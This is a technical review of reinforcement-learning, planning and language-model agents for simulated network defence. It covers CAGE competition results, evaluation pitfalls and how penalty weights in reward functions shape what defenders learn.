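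*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports average scores of -8.1 against B-line and -4.6 against Meander over 100 steps. These are better than any 100-step score in CAGE 2, but CAGE 2 gave the defender far more actions to choose from.

Cardiff's winning agent also had two specialists. King and colleagues report that it chose between them with a hand-written rule rather than a third trained policy. Kiely and colleagues counted the winner's actions and found that it placed relatively few decoys. It mostly inspected hosts and evicted red before red could gain root access, and it relied on this strategy more in longer episodes.

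The organisers concluded that hierarchical designs were the most capable class of agent, but I think the designs under that label are too varied for the conclusion to be very informative. Apple also entered a hierarchical agent, in which one policy chose the kind of action and another chose the host. It lost 120 points in total, more than the baseline PPO agent, and came 14th. Cardiff and Mindrake used a specialist for each attacker, which suits a competition with two known attackers. Even the advantage of specialists is uncertain, because King and colleagues trained one agent only against Meander, and it did slightly worse against Meander than an agent trained against both attackers.

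### Voting among many agents

Apple's team took second place with an ensemble of ordinary PPO agents, which it trained with different settings and different proportions of B-line and Meander. At each step, every agent receives the same observation and votes for an action, and the ensemble takes the action with the most votes. If three of seven agents vote to restore a server, three to place a decoy on it and one to inspect it, the ensemble breaks the tie by giving more weight to the agents that scored better in earlier tests.

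Voting helps if the agents make different mistakes, because one agent's bad choice then rarely wins. Apple's tuned single PPO agent lost 73.4 points in total, while an ensemble of seven agents lost 58.6. The team's best entry, an ensemble of five ensembles totalling 37 agents, lost 57.1. The 30 extra agents gained only 1.5 points and made each decision take about four times as long, at 28 milliseconds, which is still fast.

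This entry defended the network very differently from Cardiff's. It used many decoys, concentrating on one type of fake service against B-line and spreading several types across the network against Meander. It did better than Cardiff's agent against B-line in the longer episodes but worse against Meander.

Mindrake's agents came third, fourth and fifth with -57.05, -57.29 and -57.46. King and colleagues list Apple's entry at -56.90, but Apple's own repeat of the evaluation gave -57.14, which would have put it third, so the order of these four entries means little. Cardiff's lead of more than two points is larger than the margins King and colleagues give for the top two scores, 0.43 and 0.59.

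### How much does perfect information help?

Apple's team also trained a comparison agent that always saw the true state of the network, with no missed attacks or false alarms. It knew which attacker it was facing and used a policy trained for that attacker. It scored -54.7, only 2.4 points better than the team's best ensemble and very slightly worse than Cardiff's agent. Both of those worked from incomplete alerts.

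Wolk and colleagues attribute the small gain to the attackers' predictability. Information helps a defender only if it changes what the defender does. If B-line always attacks the same enterprise server at about the same point in the episode, an agent that has met it thousands of times can learn to place a decoy there beforehand, so even an accurate alert would not change what the agent does.

The scores for each attacker fit this explanation. Over 100 steps against Meander, whose route varies more, the fully informed agent lost 15.2 points and the ensemble lost 19.5. Against B-line, the fully informed agent lost more than the ensemble, 14.9 points compared with 11.5.

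The result against B-line also shows that -54.7 isn't the best possible score. A defender can always ignore extra information, so the best policy with full information must be at least as good as the best policy without it. Apple's comparison agent used mostly default training settings and no ensemble, so it probably didn't learn the best policy. Even an ideal defender would lose some points, because red's exploits occasionally give it root access immediately, before blue can respond.

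### A team of defenders in CAGE 4

CAGE 3, which ran from September 2022 to February 2023, replaced the single defender with several agents protecting an improvised network of drones. CAGE 4 kept the team of defenders but returned to an organisation's computer network.

Blue defends seven zones in that network, three at a headquarters and two in each of two deployed networks. Four blue agents defend one zone each, and the fifth defends the three at the headquarters. Red starts in an eighth zone, which belongs to a contractor and can't be defended by blue. King and colleagues explain that the simulator generates new zones for each episode, each with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines. An agent therefore can't rely on a fixed list of hosts, as it could in CAGE 2.

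*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) describes several other complications. Red can enter through a phishing email as well as by moving from host to host. It can scan a host quickly, with a 75 percent chance of raising an alert, or take three times as long and cut the chance to 25 percent. The simulator reports each alert only once, so an agent without memory immediately loses track of it. Blue can block traffic between zones, which hampers red but stops legitimate users from working.

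Inspecting a host or placing a decoy takes two steps, removing an intruder takes three, and restoring a host takes five. An agent must finish one action before starting another. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three mission phases, which change how important each zone is.

Each agent sees only its own part of the network and can send the others 8-bit messages. All five agents receive the same reward, which depends mainly on whether users can work and whether the attacker disrupts critical services. An agent that has just cleaned a server may therefore be penalised for a failure in another agent's zone, so training may wrongly discourage the cleaning.

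*Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, by Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, compared several ways of training a team of defensive agents, with five runs for each. PPO methods did best. Agents performed better early on when they trained with a shared critic that had access to the whole network, but agents that trained independently eventually did about as well.

The team also tried three kinds of message: an agent's next action, a count of the suspicious processes and events it had seen, and a two-bit warning of malicious activity. None brought a clear lasting benefit, and the two-bit warning made the results worse. Giving each agent a reward for its own zone also slowed learning, partly because agents with less to defend received too little feedback.

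### Who won CAGE 4

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) counts 14 entries on the final leaderboard. The winner scored -113.8 and the runner-up -118.5, while a team that does nothing scores about -6,593. King and colleagues' agent, KEEP, came fifth with -193.7.

KEEP was the highest-placed entry that didn't rely on hand-written rules (heuristics). It represents the network as a graph of connected hosts. For each host, a neural network combines the host's features with those of its neighbours and rates the possible actions on that host. The same calculation works for every host, so KEEP can defend a zone of any size without retraining.

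The top four entries used heuristics, though none came with public code. The winning team's agent flagged a host after suspicious activity and kept the flag until it had used Remove or Restore there, which made up for the simulator reporting alerts only once. PUNCH Cyber's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* describes another rule-based entry, which inspected the hosts in each zone in turn and restored any that showed signs of infection. The company reports that this routine did much better than the agents it had trained with reinforcement learning.

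In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), the organisers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, still regard teams of learning agents as attractive for large networks, because a single agent scales poorly, but they note that such teams are costly to develop. According to King and colleagues, the organisers thought the other learned entries did poorly mainly because they couldn't adapt to the randomly generated networks. The leaderboard fits that explanation, since KEEP and a rule that checks one host after another both work on a zone of any size.

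### Results since the competition

As of November 2026, none of the later results that Rice and colleagues compare had beaten the winner of the original competition.

| Defender | Score | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | -113.8 | Hand-written rules |
| Competition runner-up | -118.5 | Hand-written rules |
| H-MARL Expert | -129.5 | A fixed rule chooses between two trained policies |
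| HC-MARL, two-level version | -131.6 | A trained hierarchy with restrictions on its actions |
| ACDZero | -150.0 | A trained agent that also searches ahead |
| H-MARL Meta | -181.6 | A trained policy chooses between two trained policies |
| KEEP | -193.7 | A trained graph neural network |

Singh and colleagues built the two H-MARL agents. In both, one trained policy investigates hosts and another cleans them. H-MARL Expert uses the cleaning policy whenever it has evidence of an intruder and investigates otherwise. H-MARL Meta learns this choice instead, and it scored about the same as a team that had one ordinary PPO policy per agent and lost 179.8 points. Learning the choice was three to five times faster than training that team from scratch, but the advantage in the final score came from Expert's hand-written rule.

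Better observations also improved the agents' rewards. Singh and colleagues first gave a team of ordinary PPO agents a memory of past alerts, which improved its reward by 12 percent. Adding evidence of malicious files improved it by a further 42 percent, and recording which hosts had contacted decoys improved it by another 11 percent.

HC-MARL, a 2026 system, also depends on knowledge its designers supplied. It uses signs of compromise to restrict which actions an agent may take. Without the restriction, the score of its three-level version falls from -146.2 to -388.5. HC-MARL uses seven defenders where the competition allowed five, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

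None of these agents could realistically average 0. Singh and colleagues estimate that red takes about 60 points per episode in the contractor's zone, where blue can't act. If that estimate applies to the other agents too, a better defence might have saved the winner about 54 points an episode, H-MARL Expert about 70 and KEEP about 134.

### How much does a score reveal about security?

The difference in score between an undefended network and one defended by a trained agent is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between the top entries may be. A PPO policy draws its actions at random from the probabilities it has learned, so the same agent can defend the same network well in one run and badly in the next. The standard CAGE 4 evaluation fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those that the agent uses. Rice and colleagues found that the agent's own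 draws caused 89 percent of the variation in KEEP's results, which gives an average over 100 episodes a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the top two entries varied as much as KEEP, the 4.7-point gap between them would not show which was better.

How an agent uses its probabilities to choose actions can matter much more. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score fell from -187 to -552.

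A published score also comes from a single trained agent, and training the same design again may give a different result. After repairing faults in KEEP's training program, Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times. The resulting agents scored -317, -219 and -190, and only the last matched the released version.

An agent with a good average score can also fail disastrously in rare episodes. In CAGE 1, the agent loses 10 points for each step the operational server is stopped, but the paper on Mindrake's agent is wrong to infer from average losses below 10 that the server is on average never compromised. An agent that loses nothing in 99 episodes and 1,000 points in the hundredth also averages -10, even though red shuts the factory down in that last episode. By average score over 100 steps, this agent would have beaten Cardiff's winner against both attackers.

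A better score does not always mean that red did less damage. KEEP restores about 77 hosts per CAGE 4 episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, and each restore loses the agent one point. In Rice and colleagues' tests, this difference accounted for 40 points of H-MARL Expert's 51-point lead. Fewer restores do benefit users, because each one interrupts them. Only 46 percent of KEEP's restores hit a machine that red controlled just before the restore finished.

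Singh and colleagues therefore report the share of each agent's cleaning attempts that were on infected hosts. It was 61 percent for H-MARL Meta and 27 percent for the ordinary PPO team, although their scores were less than two points apart. Red also disrupted the critical service less often against H-MARL Meta, an average of 1.14 times per episode compared with 1.54 against the PPO team. A company would have good reason to prefer H-MARL Meta.

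## Do trained agents beat rules, planners and language models?

A trained agent's good score may not be due to its training. A short hand-written program might defend the same network equally well, or the simulator might offer so many useful actions that almost any choice helps. Comparisons so far are mixed. In CAGE 2, trained agents easily beat a simple rule, but a planning program that needs no training does about as well as the best of them. In CAGE 4, hand-written rules hold the top places. Language models have done far worse than trained agents in one simulator and far better in another.

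### Hand-written rules

The CAGE 2 organisers' rule of restoring a host after each alert lost more than eight times as many points as the baseline PPO agent. The rule is a weak comparison, though, because it never places a decoy and never uses Remove, an action that carries no penalty.

Rules did better in CAGE 4, where the top four entries relied on them. Even KEEP, the best entry that didn't rely on rules, owes its score partly to ordinary programming. While an agent is busy with a Restore or another slow action, the simulator discards any new command for that agent. If the discarded command is a Restore, the team still loses a point. KEEP's program therefore checks whether each agent is busy before getting an action from the policy.

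When Rice and colleagues switched this check off without changing the trained policy, KEEP's score fell from -187.3 to -286.9. H-MARL Expert's score fell from -136.4 to -282.4 when its similar check was switched off. Both policies had trained with the check in place, so they had never needed to learn to wait.

The same quirk can make a rule look much worse than it is. Rice and colleagues gave KEEP a supervisor, a rule that has access to the true state of the network and orders a Restore whenever red controls one of blue's hosts. Otherwise, KEEP acts as usual. When the supervisor sent its orders immediately, even to busy agents, the team scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone. When it waited until an agent was free, blue carried out exactly the same actions as with immediate orders but scored only 5.5 points worse than KEEP alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In that version,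 the team lost 36.9 more points than KEEP alone for restoring hosts but gained 31.4 points elsewhere.

That is a good result for KEEP, which has to work from incomplete alerts. KEEP did much worse against a more destructive attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote, which gains root access faster and spends more time disrupting services. Against this attacker, KEEP scored -1,116 and H-MARL Expert scored -843. A purely rule-based defender with perfect information scored about -275, according to Rice and colleagues' figures. Part of the gap comes from what the trained agents couldn't see. No real defender has perfect information, so a practical rule-based defender might do no better than they did.

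### Planning ahead in a model

A trained policy does nearly all its computing before the attack, whereas a planner works during the attack, simulating possible futures from the current situation and choosing the action with the best average result. Hammar and colleagues built C-POMCP, a planner for CAGE 2, and compared it with Cardiff's winning PPO agent.

Like Le and Stadler's agent, C-POMCP tracks the hidden state with a set of guesses. After each observation, it drops guesses that fit badly and copies those that fit well. It then picks a guess, simulates the attack from there, and records the total reward in a tree whose branches are possible actions and observations. It repeats the simulation step until its time runs out.

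The planner can't try every action equally often, so at each decision in the tree it simulates the action with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have reached the decision, n is the number that tried this action, and c controls how much the planner explores. Suppose c is 2 and 85 simulations have reached a decision. In 80 of them blue placed a decoy, for an average reward of -14, and in 5 it restored a server, for an average of -15. The formula gives -13.5 for the decoy and -13.1 for the restore. The planner tries the restore next because five attempts are too few to judge it by.

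With 145 actions at each step, the tree would quickly become too wide to search. C-POMCP narrows it with a causal graph, a map of which parts of the system affect which others. It excludes starting a decoy that is already running, cleaning a host believed to be clean, and inspecting a host already believed to be under red's control. These restrictions make the tree 90 to 95 percent smaller.

| Defender | Training | Time per decision | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
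|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff's PPO agent | 2,000 minutes | 0.0001 seconds | -13.7 | -17.2 |
| C-POMCP | None | 0.05 seconds | -25.1 | -18.3 |
| C-POMCP | None | 1 second | -17.4 | -16.3 |
| C-POMCP | None | 5 seconds | -13.2 | -16.5 |
| C-POMCP | None | 15 seconds | -13.0 | -15.9 |
| The same search without the causal graph | None | 30 seconds | -29.5 | -44.3 |

With at least five seconds per decision, C-POMCP scored slightly better than the PPO agent against both attackers. However, Hammar and colleagues used three random seeds and say that not all the differences are statistically significant, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie. Without the causal graph, the planner lost more than twice as many points, even after 30 seconds of search. Its success therefore depends heavily on knowledge that people supplied, much as the HC-MARL agents in CAGE 4 depend on hand-written limits on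 their actions.

Hammar and colleagues describe C-POMCP as two orders of magnitude more efficient in computing time than Cardiff's agent. That is true of the time needed to first reach a good defence, but the planner has to compute again at every step. At 15 seconds per decision, a 100-step episode takes 25 minutes, so after 80 episodes the planner has used as much time as the PPO agent's entire training. A 15-second decision would fit within the 30-second steps of Hammar and Stadler's intrusion-prevention agents, but it would be too slow against an attacker who needs only a second or two.

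C-POMCP also has a proof that its choices converge on the best possible ones, and PPO has no such proof. The proof assumes unlimited search time, unlimited guesses about the hidden state and exact pruning of the search tree. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and exact pruning is too hard to compute, so the program approximates it.

The planner's other advantage is that it doesn't need retraining when the network changes. When Hammar and colleagues randomised the layout of two subnets, the PPO agent's score against B-line fell to -429, while they list C-POMCP at -13.32. That score and its margin of error are identical to C-POMCP's 30-second result on the original layout, and the figures for the planner without the causal graph match in the same way. New tests on random networks would be very unlikely to reproduce both results exactly, so the planners' figures probably come from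 the original test, and the size of this advantage is uncertain.

*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) presents another planner. On a testbed, its policies recovered from attacks more effectively than a fixed recovery schedule and adapted to system changes faster than policies learned with PPO. The paper also counts more than 35 methods tested on CAGE 2.

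In CAGE 4, ACDZero scored about 44 points higher than KEEP, but it is unclear how much searching ahead contributed to that lead, because Rice and colleagues found two unexplained oddities in the published results. The version of ACDZero without search has exactly the same average and spread as the KEEP baseline, and that spread is only about a third of what Rice and colleagues measured when they ran KEEP themselves.

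### Language models as defenders

A language model can defend a network without training on the task. A program describes the current observation in words, the model replies with an action, and the program passes it to the simulator. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared a team of five such language-model agents in CAGE 4 with a team of five KEEP agents that the researchers had retrained to exchange messages.

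The language-model team, which used GPT-4o-mini, averaged -2,547 against five attackers, while the KEEP team averaged -493. Against an attacker that concentrates on disrupting critical services, the language models scored worse than no defence. They were also slower, taking 4,705 seconds per run compared with 45 seconds for KEEP, not counting KEEP's training.

KEEP had several advantages in this comparison. It was trained to maximise the score, while Castro and colleagues deliberately left the reward function out of the language model's instructions. They wanted to see how the model would act in a realistic incident, so they told it that it was a cybersecurity expert and didn't mention that the network was simulated. The instructions warned that restoring a host interrupts users, and the model avoided Restore.

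They also left out Sleep, so an agent still busy had no sensible action to choose. Castro and colleagues sorted 499 decisions from one episode into four groups by the reasons the model gave, this time using o3-mini. In one group of 101 decisions, the typical reason was that a decoy was still being set up, and the model ordered an inspection in the meantime. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards such orders.

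The choice of instructions may also have hurt the result. In an earlier test with one language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini scored -2,888 with a plain description of the task and -3,810 with the "expert" role. The role helped the other two models in that test, and Castro and colleagues used it for all the later experiments. With only two episodes per experiment, these differences could partly be luck. The gap between the two teams is too large to be luck, but it is better evidence about a small model with unsuitable instructions than about language models in general.

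#### A much better result in Cyberwheel

In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) got almost the opposite result in Cyberwheel, the simulator Mukherjee and colleagues used for their decoy experiments. They split the defence between a planner and an executor. Every five steps, the planner chooses which subnet to defend. At each step, the executor places a decoy there, isolates a host or does nothing. PPO or a language model can fill either role.

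A new PPO defender was trained for each of three network sizes, but the language models were used unchanged. The table shows the percentage of steps in which red disrupted a server, so lower numbers are better.

| Planner | Executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | 1.22 | 5.10 | 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | PPO | 16.45 | 3.20 | 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
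| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B | Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B | 0.05 | 2.80 | 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.45 | 5.75 | 14.10 |

On the largest network, the red agent disrupted a server in about 15 of every 100 steps against PPO and never against Llama-3.3-70B. The Trendyol model did badly there even though it is as large as the best Llama model and specialises in cybersecurity, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between the language models.

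These figures measure only how far red got. A defender that isolated every machine would score very well on them but make the network unusable. The simulator's reward includes a 10-point penalty for isolating a clean host, and PPO trained under that penalty. But Doppalapudi and colleagues report neither the total rewards nor how many hosts each defender isolated, so the language model may have won by causing much more disruption.

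The paper's conclusion that a better planner helps little also needs more support. On the largest network, three language models produced identical results on all three of the paper's measures when PPO was the executor. Either the models all chose the same subnets, or the PPO executor behaved the same way whatever they chose. The paper leaves an obvious test, a PPO planner with a language-model executor, to future work. Each result comes from 20 episodes with a single random seed.

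The two studies don't contradict each other. Doppalapudi and colleagues used a larger model, only three kinds of action and one scripted attacker. Their model also received a fading record of past alerts and an estimate of how far the attack had progressed. Castro and colleagues' agents received the current step and the result of their last action, in a simulator that reports each alert only once. Neither study tested a leading model of late 2026.

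#### Combining language models with training

*Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a language model as an adviser to PPO in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. The model recommends ways to deal with particular hosts, such as inspecting or restoring them. If PPO chooses a recommended action, it receives

adjusted reward = original reward + β × w

where w is the strength of the recommendation and β sets the influence of the advice. If β is 0.5 and w is 1, for example, a recommended Restore costs 0.5 points instead of 1. Recommendations expire after a while, so PPO doesn't keep following advice about an intrusion that is over.

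Other researchers train the language model itself for incident response, but mostly by imitation. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) adapts a DeepSeek model by training it to predict, word by word, the recorded responses to about 68,000 security incidents. A model trained by imitation gets no reward for how its responses affect the network, so it can learn a poor response as readily as a good one.

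*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) trains a language model on incident logs paired with response plans and written reasoning, then also uses it as a planner. During an incident, the model proposes several actions, simulates the recovery each would lead to, and filters out those based on invented facts. If the alerts it predicted don't match the ones that arrive, it corrects its estimate of the attack and plans again. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) also adapts a language model to incident response. Its code, data and testbed are public, so others can compare it with a PPO agent under the same conditions.

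### Weaknesses in the published evidence

McFadden and colleagues looked for common mistakes in applying deep reinforcement learning to security. They began with 1,603 papers, kept those from leading venues or with an average of more than 10 citations a year, and then removed off-topic work, which left 66 papers from 2018 to 2025. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls, giving it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They agreed on 81.5 percent of their initial judgments and settled the rest by discussion.

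| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't show that training had settled on a stable policy | 42.4% | 28.8% |
| It leaves out training settings | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| It doesn't examine variation between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| It ignores the fact that the agent can't see everything | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| It doesn't fully define the observations, actions, rewards or rules | 6.1% | 53.0% |
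| It doesn't prepare the agent for changes in attackers or systems | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| It doesn't separate the policy's contribution from that of the environment | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| It doesn't justify using reinforcement learning | 12.1% | 31.8% |
| It uses an oversimplified environment | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Its model of the task is wrong | 25.8% | 9.1% |
| It makes assumptions that a real system couldn't meet | 15.2% | 13.6% |

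Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, including partial cases. Calculated from the individual figures, the average for full pitfalls alone is about three per paper.

The survey is only indirect evidence about network defence. Of its 66 papers, 7 concern autonomous cyber defence, 15 are about disguising malware and similar samples, and 15 are about detecting intrusions. McFadden and colleagues excluded multi-agent systems, so the survey leaves out the teams of agents that defend CAGE 4. They also don't publish results for individual papers, so the percentages for the seven relevant ones could be much higher or lower than those for the whole survey.

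These problems do occur in network defence. The most common is a failure to show convergence. Evidence that the policy had stopped changing much by the end of training was fully or partly missing in 71.2 percent of the papers. In an experiment by Rice and colleagues, stopping after 100 rounds of training would have led a researcher to choose the worse design. They trained KEEP from scratch with and without the check for busy agents, using four pairs of runs, and then tested both versions with the check on. After 100 rounds, the version trained without the check was ahead in all four pairs, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 rounds on, it was behind in all four.

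Two thirds of the papers gave too little attention to variation between training runs, which can be large, as it was for KEEP. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. Hammar and colleagues used only three seeds, and Doppalapudi and colleagues used only one.

#### Why compare an agent with random actions?

A trained agent's score depends on both what its policy learned and how much the environment helps it. MiniCAGE, for example, automatically picks the strongest decoy for a host, so an agent can place good decoys without learning which ones work. To measure the policy's own contribution, McFadden and colleagues recommend comparing the trained agent with one that chooses at random from the same actions. Any advantage over this baseline comes from better choices. In their own test, agents altered records of a malware program's behaviour to get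 past a detector, and random changes achieved a large part of what trained agents did. They also recommend giving competing methods the same information and actions, so that differences in these aren't mistaken for differences in decision-making.

In CAGE 2, an agent that acts at random loses about a third fewer points than one that does nothing, probably because most of the available actions start decoys, so a random agent spends about seven steps in ten trying to place one. Random actions save 1,097 points compared with doing nothing, the one-line restore rule saves 2,288, and the baseline PPO agent saves 3,017. PPO's advantage over the restore rule is therefore 728 points, or about a quarter of its total saving. A more carefully written rule might reduce that share.

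## How do weighted penalties distort what an agent learns?

A reward function that adds up penalties also sets the trade-offs between them. In CAGE 2, restoring a host carries a penalty of 1 point, the same as leaving an office computer under red's control for ten steps or a server for one. Training pushes an agent to act on these trade-offs, whether or not the network's owner would agree with them.

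### What a restore is worth in CAGE 2

Suppose red has root access on a host and would keep it for the rest of the episode. Restoring the host avoids the penalty for that host in every remaining step. The last column shows how many steps it takes for the avoided penalties to add up to the penalty for the restore itself.

| Host under red's control | Penalty per step | Steps until a restore repays its price |
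|---|---|---|
| Office computer | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ordinary operational host | 0.1 | 10 |
| Enterprise server | 1 | 1 |
| Operational server | 1 | 1 |
| Operational server after an Impact | 11 | Less than 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent needs 11 steps instead of 10 to make up the direct penalty for restoring an office computer. If it restores one in the last nine steps of an episode, it can't make up that penalty.

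Restoring a host saves less if red attacks it again immediately. Red can exploit the host in the next step and regain root access in the one after, so the restore saves only two steps of penalties, worth 0.2 points on an office computer and 2 points on a server. Counting direct penalties alone, blue should restore servers immediately and mostly leave red in control of office computers.

But red can reach the servers only through an office computer. If leaving one under red's control raises the chance of a ten-step shutdown of the operational server by one percentage point, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10 × 11, or 1.1 points, which is more than the penalty for a restore.

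A perfect learner would take this into account, because the return includes later penalties, but it is hard to learn by trial and error. A restore incurs its penalty immediately and every time, while any benefit comes many steps later and depends on everything else blue does as red works through the enterprise servers.

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates and colleagues list other questionable penalties in the same reward. The penalty for losing the operational server is no larger than for losing an enterprise server, although red needs only one more action after taking the operational server to cause the 10-point penalty. Losing one of the three ordinary operational hosts carries the same small penalty as losing an office computer, although those hosts are closer to the operational server. This does no harm against B-line, which never touches those hosts, but an agent trained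 with these penalties might neglect them against an attacker that did.

The weights given to attack and defence costs can even determine whether an agent is worth using. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) scores each defender by adding the cost of the attack to the cost of the defence, then varies the weight of each. Against one attacker, the attack would have to cost roughly 30 percent more before any of the agents beat a defender that does nothing. Against another, a trained agent would still beat that defender if the attack cost 30 percent less.

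Designers don't always make penalties easy to find. Rice and colleagues calculate that restores account for 41.4 percent of the points KEEP loses in CAGE 4, yet the reward tables in the competition's instructions omit this penalty. Research on self-driving cars has gone further in checking reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to those in 19 publications and found several common design flaws.

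### Scoring agents without using their rewards

The rewards of two agents trained on different reward functions are on different scales, so comparing them directly means little. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) dealt with this by also recording the original CAGE 2 score for every agent, but that score contains the original prices. Bates and colleagues count compromised hosts instead. Their ground truth score for one step is

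score = max(hosts compromised partway through the step, hosts compromised at the end of the step)

and they average it over the steps of an episode. Lower is better.

The first term captures break-ins that the reward misses. Suppose red moves first in Yawning Titan and takes over the entry node, and blue restores it before the step ends. Under a reward of -1 per compromised node, blue receives no penalty because the network is clean when the simulator calculates the reward, but the ground truth score for the step is 1.

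A blue agent that restores the entry node at every step earns a perfect reward for the whole episode, even though the red agent attacks in 90 percent of steps and breaks in about 90 times. The blue agent's ground truth score is 0.9, the best possible when red moves first.

The ground truth score also has its own weights. It counts a compromised office computer as much as a compromised operational server and gives no weight to interrupting users. It also requires the true state of the network, so Bates and colleagues intend it for simulators, not live defence.

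### Five reward functions in Yawning Titan

Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards, which are zero in most situations, with two dense ones.

| Reward function | Reward at each step in Yawning Titan |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised |
| Sparse negative | -1 if every node is compromised |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no node is compromised, -1 if every node is |
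| Dense negative | -1 for each compromised node |
| Complex dense negative | -1 for each compromised node, -0.5 for a restore, -0.25 for a decoy |

The last of these is a simplified version of the rewards in popular cyber gyms. Yawning Titan's default reward deducts 10 points for isolating a node and 8 for adding a deceptive one, and it adds 0.5 for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the size of these numbers.

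The researchers trained PPO agents on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes, with 25 training runs for every combination of settings. Training took 0.5 million steps on the smallest network and 2.5 million on the largest. They then tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

They also varied who moved first. In some experiments red always did, and in others blue did. In a third version, which they call random, chance decided who moved first at the start of the episode and the order then switched at every step, so red sometimes moved twice before blue could respond.

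The table gives the average ground truth scores for agents that could scan, restore and place decoys.

| Reward function | All sizes and orders | 50 nodes, red first | 50 nodes, blue first | 50 nodes, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
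| Dense negative | 6.29 | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |

When red moved first in the 50-node network, all 25 agents trained on each of the two best rewards found the best possible policy. None of the agents trained on the other three did. (One published figure behind these averages must be wrong. The paper lists 8.73 compromised nodes for the complex dense reward in a network of five. A figure of about 1.65 would fit the overall average of 6.21.)

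The random order was much harder. McFadden and colleagues also found this sensitivity to timing in MiniCAGE. Even under the best reward, red held 18 of the 50 nodes on average. In a 10-node network with the random order, red still held only about one node under the two best rewards, but between six and seven under the dense rewards.

Results with a Deep Q-Network were similar overall. The two best rewards scored 1.12 and 1.48, and the dense ones scored 3.80 and 5.44. When blue moved first, however, the dense negative reward scored 0.77, better than the sparse positive-negative reward (1.25) and the sparse positive reward (2.12).

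#### Why the sparse negative reward stops teaching

An agent with the sparse negative reward loses a point only when red holds the entire network. Once it has learned to keep at least one node clean, its reward is 0 whether red holds 49 nodes or none. The critic correctly predicts 0, so every action has an advantage of 0 and PPO gets no signal to change the policy.

When red moved first, these agents earned an average reward of 0.0, the maximum, even though red held an average of 9.3 nodes across the five network sizes. The defence can learn less from the reward as it gets better at avoiding total defeat.

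#### When the sparse positive reward is too rare

The sparse positive reward has the opposite weakness, because an agent must reach a clean network before it can learn anything. Every episode in these experiments starts with a clean or nearly clean network, but Bates and colleagues warn that other tasks may lack this advantage.

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier version of the study with three of the five rewards, reports a setting in which the reward signal nearly disappeared. Blue moved first and had no decoys. It could restore a node, but red then attacked again in 90 percent of steps, so a step could end with a clean network only if red did nothing.

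If red holds one node, an agent that restores nodes without mistakes needs about ten steps on average to clean the network. If red holds five, it needs about fifty, because each restore makes lasting progress only when red happens to pause. An untrained agent makes many mistakes, so it rarely receives a reward.

| Nodes (blue first, no decoys) | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
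| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

The dense reward worked better on networks of 10 or more nodes, because it gives an agent a higher score for holding red to three nodes than for letting it have four. Decoys solved this problem for the sparse reward by stopping attacks before they succeed, so blue can keep the network clean even when red doesn't pause. Sparse positive agents with decoys scored a perfect 0 on networks of up to 20 nodes. Adding the penalty for total defeat also helped. All 25 agents trained on the resulting sparse positive-negative reward found the best policy for the 10-node network without decoys.

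### Did the prices cause the difference?

Badly chosen penalty weights probably don't explain why the dense agents failed in Yawning Titan. The dense negative reward does not penalise any action and treats every node alike. When red moves first, an agent can earn the maximum reward of 0 by restoring the entry node at every step, which is the policy the sparse agents found. The dense negative agents averaged about -493 per episode across the five network sizes, so they also did badly by their own reward.

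The action penalties in the complex dense reward don't change the best policy in this setting either. Restoring the entry node incurs a penalty of 0.5 points per step, while leaving it alone incurs at least 1 and lets red spread. The two dense rewards also had almost the same overall score, 6.21 and 6.29, although only one penalised actions.

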